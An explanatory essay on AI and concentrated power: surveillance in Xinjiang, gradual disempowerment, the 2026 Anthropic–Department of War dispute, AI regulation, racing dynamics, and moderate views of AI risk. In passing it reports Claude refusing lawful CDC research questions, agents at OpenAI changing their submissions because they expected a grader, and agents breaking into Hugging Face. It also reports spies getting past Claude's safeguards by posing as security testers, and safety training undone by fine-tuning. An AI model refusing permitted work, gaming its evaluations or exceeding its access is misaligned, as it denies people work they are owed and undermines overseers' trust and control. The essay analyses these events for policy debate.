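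Xinjiang is the clearest case of software choosing the victims of mass repression, but the repression also required an enormous number of people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 security jobs advertised in the region in a single year, and the Communist Party sent more than a million officials to stay with local families and report on them. Someone also leaked the bulletin. An AI system that replaced these workers would remove the expense of employing them and most of the potential leakers, but no system in Xinjiang has yet come close to doing that.

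Language models could take over some of the reading and judging. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to train a language model to find politically sensitive posts. One example used an old saying about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which a simple list of banned words would miss. The dataset's owner is unknown. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would warn of Uyghurs' movements, based on travel bookings and police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built it. Both cases are better evidence of what officials and contractors want than of what their systems can do.

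### What a ruler would still have to fear

Caplan argues that totalitarian governments miss disasters partly because people fear that reporting bad news will look disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported record harvests while some 30 million people starved.

AI could correct the harvest figures by estimating crops from satellite pictures, so a future Mao wouldn't have to rely on officials who lie to protect their careers. It would be much less useful for learning what people think. The more a government represses its people, the more carefully they hide their views, and the less an AI system can learn from what they write. The political scientist Eddie Yang has called this the digital dictator's dilemma. Censorship also damages the models. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about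 Chinese politics to various language models and found that Chinese ones refused more often and gave more inaccurate answers. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for his own use, but it would still lack the opinions that people were too afraid to write down.

Rulers must also trust whoever runs their machines. A dictator who replaces 100,000 policemen with software would depend instead on a few hundred engineers, any of whom might plant a secret loyalty in it. If he had AI do the engineers' work as well, he would depend entirely on a system he could not inspect, and the experiments in auditing tampered models give little assurance that he would detect tampering. AI could even make a palace coup easier, since a plotter would need to corrupt one model instead of winning over a general staff.

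A dictator's foreign rivals would have AI of their own. As long as some of them were free and prosperous, his officials could still compare their country with others, and his enemies could still arm themselves. Nick Bostrom suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in his chapter that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. The main reason to doubt his reply is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which could turn a lead of a few months into a very large advantage.

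A tyranny's rivals could also be tyrannies. In *1984*, three totalitarian superstates fight one another forever, and no official in any of them can see a better life abroad. If most countries bought the same tools of control, the world could drift towards something like this without any one country conquering the rest. But each state would have to keep up with its rivals, so all of them would go on taking risks, and any of them might collapse and liberalise. A world of rival tyrannies would probably be less stable than one world government.

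### Losing control without a tyrant

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a permanent loss of human influence in which nobody seizes power. They begin with the economy. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People earn money because their work is useful, and firms compete to supply what those people want.

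If AI did the same work better and more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose to competitors that replaced theirs. Wages would shrink, and people would have less influence as customers. The government would raise more of its money from AI companies and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or similar sources and can be less attentive to its citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has a great deal of oil and has remained thoroughly democratic, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

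Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state share out the profits from AI would only shift the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favour. In the past, ideas that ruined a community tended to die out with it, but an idea that AI systems spread among themselves could survive however much it harmed people.

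They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich but no longer affect anything important. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live, which could end in human extinction.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, makes the main objection. It accepts that AI could remove old limits on harmful culture, but argues that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest. If everybody's AI did what its owner wanted, people could own shares in AI companies, have an expert system manage their money and vote for taxes. Their AI advisers could also warn them if they were losing control, so it is hard to see why they would let that happen.

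One reply is that an AI system may serve an institution without serving any person in it. A tax office's system might faithfully raise revenue and a company's might faithfully raise profits, while nobody could change the course of either institution. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has almost no say in it. Ownership is also less secure than it sounds. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but somebody who lives only on dividends depends completely on the state to protect that income. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that states and corporations pursue goals too. They would presumably get better AI along with everybody else, and could afford more of it.

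The example of the monarchy also counts against the theory, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him. People who saw their income and influence disappearing might fight as well, starting with their votes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to interrupt it.

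On balance, the reply shows that obedient AI would not be enough to keep people in control, but it does not explain why the loss of control would be permanent when people would still have the means to reverse it for many years. Gradual disempowerment is more convincing as an account of how a democracy might weaken until somebody could take it over.

### Comparison with extinction

Philosophers who study existential risk usually put permanent tyranny in the same class as extinction because both would destroy humanity's long-term potential. By that standard, a tyranny's duration matters more than its cruelty. A world tyranny that fell after 1,000 years would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though about forty generations would have lived under it, while a mild one that lasted forever might.

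Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. That is plausible for the world of *1984*, whose rulers want their subjects to suffer. He also notes that a regime that made its people docile with drugs or genetic engineering would have less need for violence, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Most people would probably choose Huxley's world over extinction. Whether a permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction therefore depends on what life under it would be like.

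Extinction is certainly irreversible, but a regime's permanence can only be predicted. Hitler promised a Reich that would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. As long as people are alive, a flaw in the machines, a quarrel among the rulers or an unforeseen event might free them. A tyranny that looks permanent should therefore count as somewhat less bad than extinction, unless life under it would be worse than death.

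The comparison affects policy because some protections against extinction would make tyranny easier. A world authority able to inspect every laboratory might prevent an engineered pandemic, but it would also be close to Caplan's worst case. He thinks a small chance of totalitarianism is worth accepting if humanity is otherwise doomed, but warns that people have often exaggerated such dangers. The authority might also fail to stop a pandemic if doctors were afraid to report an outbreak to it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about a new virus.

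## What restrains governments and companies

Anyone who wanted to misuse a powerful AI system would have to get past laws and courts, competitors, their own employees, any refusals trained into the model and perhaps a treaty. The third premise of the argument is that these restraints will fail. Several could fail together, because a government that can frighten a company's managers may have little to fear from the company's engineers. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested several of these restraints at once.

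### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms. Military users could have Claude analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive hacking. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off.

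In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can already buy a lot of commercial data about citizens without a warrant, and AI could assemble it into a file on each person.

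On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

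The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here". The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

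Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two laws. Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, but by the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

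The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. The second law, passed in 2018, covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that it applies even without a bad motive. Anthropic could not alter a delivered model, but it would train every later version, and the military could not keep using an old one. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deceit, not at restrictions that a supplier states openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

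On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November. Unless it intervenes, the Department can keep Anthropic out of military contracts. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the other designation and the measures that agencies took with it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit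 Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Anthropic did not give in, and it survived, going public in November at a value of almost two trillion dollars. But its refusal probably deprived the Pentagon of little, since the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. Both courts considered only how the government may treat a company that won't help, not whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

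### Who should decide

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that missions depend on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

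There are strong arguments against letting an AI company restrain the military. Voters can remove a president but did not elect Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a commander cannot plan around software that might refuse an order. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Department feared deaths if Claude stopped cooperating during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and that it had no objection.

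One argument for Anthropic's side is that the company that tests a model knows best where it fails. Another is that elections are a weak check on secret programmes. Voters cannot punish surveillance they have never heard of, and a government that could watch all its opponents might not have to face a fair election.

The government's argument is a good reason for it to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop others from dealing with the company that refused. Allowing "all lawful uses" protects the public only from uses that the law forbids.

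### The rules in force

Most AI laws apply to companies. They make dangerous behaviour expensive, or at least visible.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | A government's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks | Bans some uses by police and public bodies, but exempts military and national security systems |
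| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Large developers must publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Leaves out risks from lawful federal activity |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar plans, with incident reports within 72 hours | Aimed at developers |
| Illinois employment law | In force since January | Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate | Covers state agencies, but only as employers |
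| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

Penalties for AI developers can be much larger in the European Union than in California. California can fine a developer up to a million dollars per violation, a negligible amount for a company worth two trillion. The European Commission can order a model off the European market and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 1.5 billion dollars for a firm with sales of 50 billion. The threat of losing a market has worked before. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about a month later, after making changes.

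The accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI has no penalties. According to NDTV Profit, he called it "morally binding". Its outside auditors might still reveal information the public would not otherwise learn, if the companies give them access and let them publish.

None of these rules would stop an American president from using AI against the public. The Constitution and the surveillance laws still apply, but Congress passed most of those laws before AI could read everyone's messages. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic's two contract terms were unusual because they set specific limits that the Pentagon could not change alone, and the Pentagon responded by dropping Anthropic as a contractor.

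Congress could put such limits into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) outlined the dispute for members of Congress in April. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A bill that restrained the executive would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. If Congress does act, it will most likely do so through the annual defence bill, which it passed over his veto in January 2021.

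Rules for companies have better prospects, since OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, according to Reuters. But a federal law might override stricter state laws. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposal to block such laws for ten years, so the new Congress may also resist overriding them.

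### Models that refuse

A developer can also train a model to refuse to help with such misuse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing the values and behaviour it tries to train into the model. One of its few absolute rules is that Claude must never help any person or group to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Claude is meant to refuse such requests, as a soldier or an official might, even if they come from Anthropic.

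Under the constitution, Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by how someone gains it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the person acts openly. These tests are sensible, but Claude has to apply them to what the user chooses to tell it. The GTG-1002 spies got past Claude's ordinary safeguards partly by claiming to be security testers.

The developer can train this rule out of the model, like any other refusal. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if it concludes that Anthropic is guilty of extreme misconduct. Claude may stop helping, but it should not deceive or sabotage. This restriction makes sense because developers need to be able to correct a model whose values have turned out wrong, but it also means that a chief executive planning a coup could retrain a model that had refused to help.

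Anyone who stole Claude's weights would have much the same power. Under the constitution, Claude should withdraw its help if it has strong evidence of such a theft, but the thief can train that behaviour away too. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says in it that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

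In one documented case, in 2025, Claude hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by refusing to answer some of their questions. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to enable the use. This was probably the right outcome, but it shows how quickly a maker can lift a refusal when it wants to.

The D.C. Circuit counted that episode against Anthropic. According to the majority, training that could make a model refuse lawful military orders can help justify excluding its developer, whatever the developer's motives. A developer that trained its models to refuse unlawful orders might also be excluded, because in a constitutional crisis the government would insist that its orders were lawful.

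### Why rivals race

Competitors can restrain a company, because customers may switch to them if it behaves badly. But a company that is cautious may also fall behind its competitors. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race towards AGI or hold back. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
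| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this table and argue that advocates of racing use the wrong numbers. They put the payoff at 1, not 2, when both sides race, for several reasons. A race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a preventive war by a state that expects to lose, and obedient AI would prevent only some of them. Treaties and laws take time to negotiate, however good the AI becomes. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.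 And discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if competition keeps its developer from stopping.

They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the rest. It might need a lead of many generations of AI, and its rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project before it got that far ahead.

With only these two changes, A would get 3 by either choice if B held back and would still do better by racing if B raced, so restraint is not yet attractive. The conclusion depends on a third change, in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. A's best choice is then to do whatever B does. With these numbers, A does better on average by holding back if there is more than a one in three chance that B will too. That threshold is only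 an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters. A sceptic could fairly object that the benefits of cooperation are themselves in dispute.

The strongest objection is that a state that slows down lets a worse one take the lead. For an American who is sure that China will race, only the right-hand column of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table applies, and there racing is still the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, but they deny that any rival is. They argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that it has no choice. They cite a 2025 study that found no good evidence that China was racing towards AGI, though that study is already rather old for this subject. They also suggest that if a race might cause human extinction, losing to a rival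 could be the lesser evil, a possibility their table leaves out.

The reply is most convincing when one side's choice has little effect on the other's. This may well be true of a single company among several close competitors. It is less true of the United States and China, which watch each other closely and can each make restraint worthwhile for the other.

### A withdrawn pledge and a resignation

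In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

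Stopping only when well ahead is a reasonable policy for one company, since a pause that rivals ignored might achieve little, but it works badly if every leading developer adopts it. If they are all within a few months of one another, none of them will stop. The training pauses of summer 2026 show that companies will still halt for a few weeks after a frightening incident, but the old pledge was meant to take effect before one.

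In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he was probably sincere. A resignation like this can alert the public, but it also removes a critic from the company, which can hire a replacement.

Employees have more power when they act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract expire. Other firms took over the work, and in 2025 Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

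Employees can also undo a restraint on their company. OpenAI's board was set up so that it could overrule the company's commercial interests. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of those employees owned shares whose value depended on the outcome.

Some employees have supported a rival company's stand against the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google staff filed in support of Anthropic in March, in their personal capacities. Such employees would have less influence if AI could do their research.

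### Agreements between states

Two arms treaties show how much compliance depends on inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it.

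An AI treaty would fall somewhere between the two. Large data centres are easy to find, but an outside observer cannot tell what a model inside is learning. Inspectors inside might learn commercial or military secrets. As training methods improve, developers will also need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, so a limit based on visible data centres would slowly lose its effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour such agreements, admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing them.

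States might instead restrain one another with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that any state close to building superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first secretly, then by cyberattack and as a last resort with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy some time, but warn that if AI made data centres very hard to hack, states would have only missiles left, and one might fire them at the wrong building because of a mistaken report.

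The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of meetings it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

The channel is most useful against instability. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, the US government could explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and the Chinese government might believe it. The channel does not protect against misuse, because a government planning an attack would not report its plans.

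### One government, one company or many

Any choice about who should hold the most powerful AI brings a danger. If one government held it alone, its leader could use it to stay in power permanently. If one company held it, the government might come to depend on that company for defence.

If many governments or companies had powerful AI, no single one could easily dominate the others, but there would be more chances for one to do something terrible. Suppose that each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year (an invented figure). With 50 of them, the annual risk of at least one disaster would rise from 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, if their risks were independent. They would also have more reason to race each other.

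The danger of spreading an AI ability widely depends on whether others who have it can defend themselves against its misuse. In hacking they often can, because the same AI that finds a flaw can help repair it. But a contagious germ can spread around the world while others are still working on a vaccine. It may therefore make sense to share most AI abilities widely but restrict the most dangerous biological ones to very few users. Cotra's rule that a company must sell any model it uses internally would be much safer with an exception for those abilities, but somebody would have to decide who gets the exception.

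One compromise is to divide control, so that companies build the systems, governments regulate them, and neither can use them freely without the other's consent. This works only if each side can refuse the other. A company's refusal is effective only if no competitor takes the contract, and a government can refuse a company only while it has another supplier that is nearly as good.

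## Moderate views of AI risk

Many people who want to restrain governments and companies do not expect AI to cause a global catastrophe. These moderates reject different premises of the argument that it could. Some think AI will spread slowly enough for society to build defences, so the restraints will hold. Others see AI as a familiar kind of dangerous tool, or think talk of doom mainly benefits the companies. Another group expects severe disasters but thinks people will recover from them.

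### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed of these views in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that might outgrow human control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for so large a change. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it does not affect their argument.

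The argument begins with a distinction between capability, or what a system can do, and power, or how far it can affect the world. A model might be able to run an electricity grid better than any engineer, for example, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful. As Kalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

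Narayanan and Kapoor expect such connections to come slowly, because firms have to turn a method into a product, adopt it and then reorganise their work around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

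One of their examples shows why caution is sensible. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors already knew about.

If the effects of AI take decades to arrive, ordinary institutions have time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to strengthen defences instead of restricting who can have powerful models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call restriction "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Restriction fails if a powerful model leaks or a foreign developer publishes an equally good one, but secure software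 and early disease detection still help. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and investor, writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that wide access to AI is a defence against it.

### What happened in 2026

American firms have been adopting AI at roughly the slow pace that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use it. The figure does not measure how much work each firm gives to AI. Kalish expects the profit motive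 and the race between the United States and China to speed adoption, but the survey shows little sign of this so far.

Hacking has become much faster. In 2024 the fastest quarter of attackers took almost five hours to steal data from a system they had broken into. By 2025, equipped with AI, they took just over one hour. Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* reports these figures from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security, and adds that a typical firm may take days to notice a breach. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) reports a warning from the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years".

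Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded much of this. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they write that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking because they had paid too little attention to how uneven its abilities are. They also write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they neglected accidents during development and testing because they had mostly considered models in widespread use.

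Hacking is an exception to the general rule of slow adoption because an attacker needs no one's permission. A hospital has to test a new tool, train its staff and satisfy a regulator, while an intruder can just run the program. The victim's caution can even help the attacker. Kara Sprague, head of the security company HackerOne, says in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers will press the advantage in 2026* (2025) that attackers gained ground in 2025 largely because they had no corporate approvals or testing to slow them down. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that many poorly protected organisations have relied on not being worth attacking. They will lose that protection as AI makes each attack cheaper.

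Other specialists interpret the same period differently. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, told Schneider in *Cyber Apocalypse, Now* that AI had so far favoured defenders, partly by finding many bugs for them to fix. People have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, but none has occurred. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes possible changes in the balance between attackers and defenders as significant but "difficult to measure", so the disagreement between Sprague and Saxe remains unresolved.

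The adoption figures have limited relevance to misuse, because a hostile intelligence service does not have to wait for the average American firm to adopt AI, and a company can use its own model as soon as training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow change in the labour market and resilience to misuse as separate arguments. The survey supports the first but not the second, which depends on whether defences against misuse are effective.

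*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement* gives discouraging evidence about how well governments prepare for catastrophes. It cites a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Even after Covid, governments paid for only a fraction of what was needed.

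Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should spend far more on resilience. They warn that governments that do not may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. The advice is sensible, but the pandemic record gives little reason to expect institutions to follow it.

Resilience also works better against outsiders than against a government. Stockpiled vaccines are useful no matter who released the germ, but a government that misuses AI may control the state's courts, police forces and regulators. Giving its opponents access to AI helps somewhat, though a government can usually run far more copies of an AI system.

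Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that dangerous behaviour would become visible while it was still weak has held up well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little serious harm and left plenty of traces. The public reaction was fierce. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is still an open question whether companies will change their behaviour as a result, and they treat the answer as a test of their own approach. Their prediction is less comforting about tampered models and coups, because the people behind those would try to avoid giving any early sign.

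### A dangerous tool in human hands

"p(Doom) Is Stupid," a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, takes its name from slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic claims about technology. They think the lesson from that work also applies to AI. New risks, in their view, usually resemble old ones, and the precautions that would help are less novel and more readily available than either people who predict catastrophe or their critics suppose.

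They regard AI as a powerful tool that governments, criminals and others can use to do terrible damage, even if it is not conscious or independent. They call a nuclear holocaust brought about with AI "unthinkable" even if it left survivors. So they accept most of the case about misuse, but they object to making extinction the standard for judging AI safety, and they think rogue AI draws attention away from what people might do with obedient AI.

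History supports the claim that new hacking risks resemble old ones. Lawfare cites a 1991 American report, *Computers at Risk*, which warned of "patient and motivated" attackers with large resources, a description that fits state hacking groups today. But an old danger can become much worse if it becomes more common. In 1991 such an attacker needed a trained staff, but by 2026 a lone activist could run campaigns that would once have required one.

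The essay's argument against the idea of misalignment is weaker. The two writers call the idea incoherent because people describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys an order to help make a bioweapon and when it disobeys by hacking a website to find an answer. They add that there is no single human will for a model to be aligned with, since armies are building AI weapons to kill. The first objection shows only that people use the term loosely, since the bioweapon case is misuse and the hacking case is misalignment. The second is sound, but it is a reason to worry more about whose orders an obedient system follows.

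They are also a little unfair to RAND's study of extinction when they ask why an AI able to take over factories to heat the planet could not make more nuclear warheads. Warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and closely watched, while ordinary chemical plants can make greenhouse gases.

People who fear rogue AI have a more basic reply to the idea that AI is a tool like any other, which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives in an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Nobody writes a trained model's rules, so its makers often cannot explain why it misbehaved or correct a faulty line of code, as programmers usually can with ordinary software. This makes finding and fixing faults, one of the most familiar safeguards, much harder.

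A defender of the essay could answer that people safely use many things they do not understand. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody explained how it worked until 1971, but doctors could rely on it because long experience showed what it did. The comparison is limited because a pill behaves the same way in a trial as in a patient's home, while the agents at OpenAI changed what they submitted because they expected a grader to check their work. Testing such systems is still useful, but good results are weaker evidence than they are for a drug.

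### Harm that AI already does

The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of AI doom is harmful as well as mistaken. They say it flatters AI companies by making their products seem almost godlike, and draws attention from the harm that firms and states already do with AI. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that the real dangers were the exploitation of workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Bender and Hanna made the case at length in *The AI Con* (2025).

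After the British government's first AI Safety Summit, Ahmed (2023) wrote in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* that the summit had focused on a remote threat to human existence and disregarded the kinds of harm AI had already caused. Errors by AI systems had denied people state benefits, and some refugees had been denied asylum because their testimony was badly translated.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to help choose which families to investigate for childcare benefit fraud. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats and demanded large repayments, which ruined many of them. The government resigned over this in January 2021. The program was far simpler than a frontier model, and it caused harm because officials trusted it and parents had no effective way to object.

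These critics think governments and companies are already misusing AI. They do not believe that the systems are anywhere near as powerful as the companies claim, and they reject predictions of an apocalypse. But they have more in common with people who fear an AI-enabled tyranny than the tone of the debate suggests. The police software in Xinjiang, for example, already does harm, and it is also some of the best evidence of what a more automated dictatorship might do.

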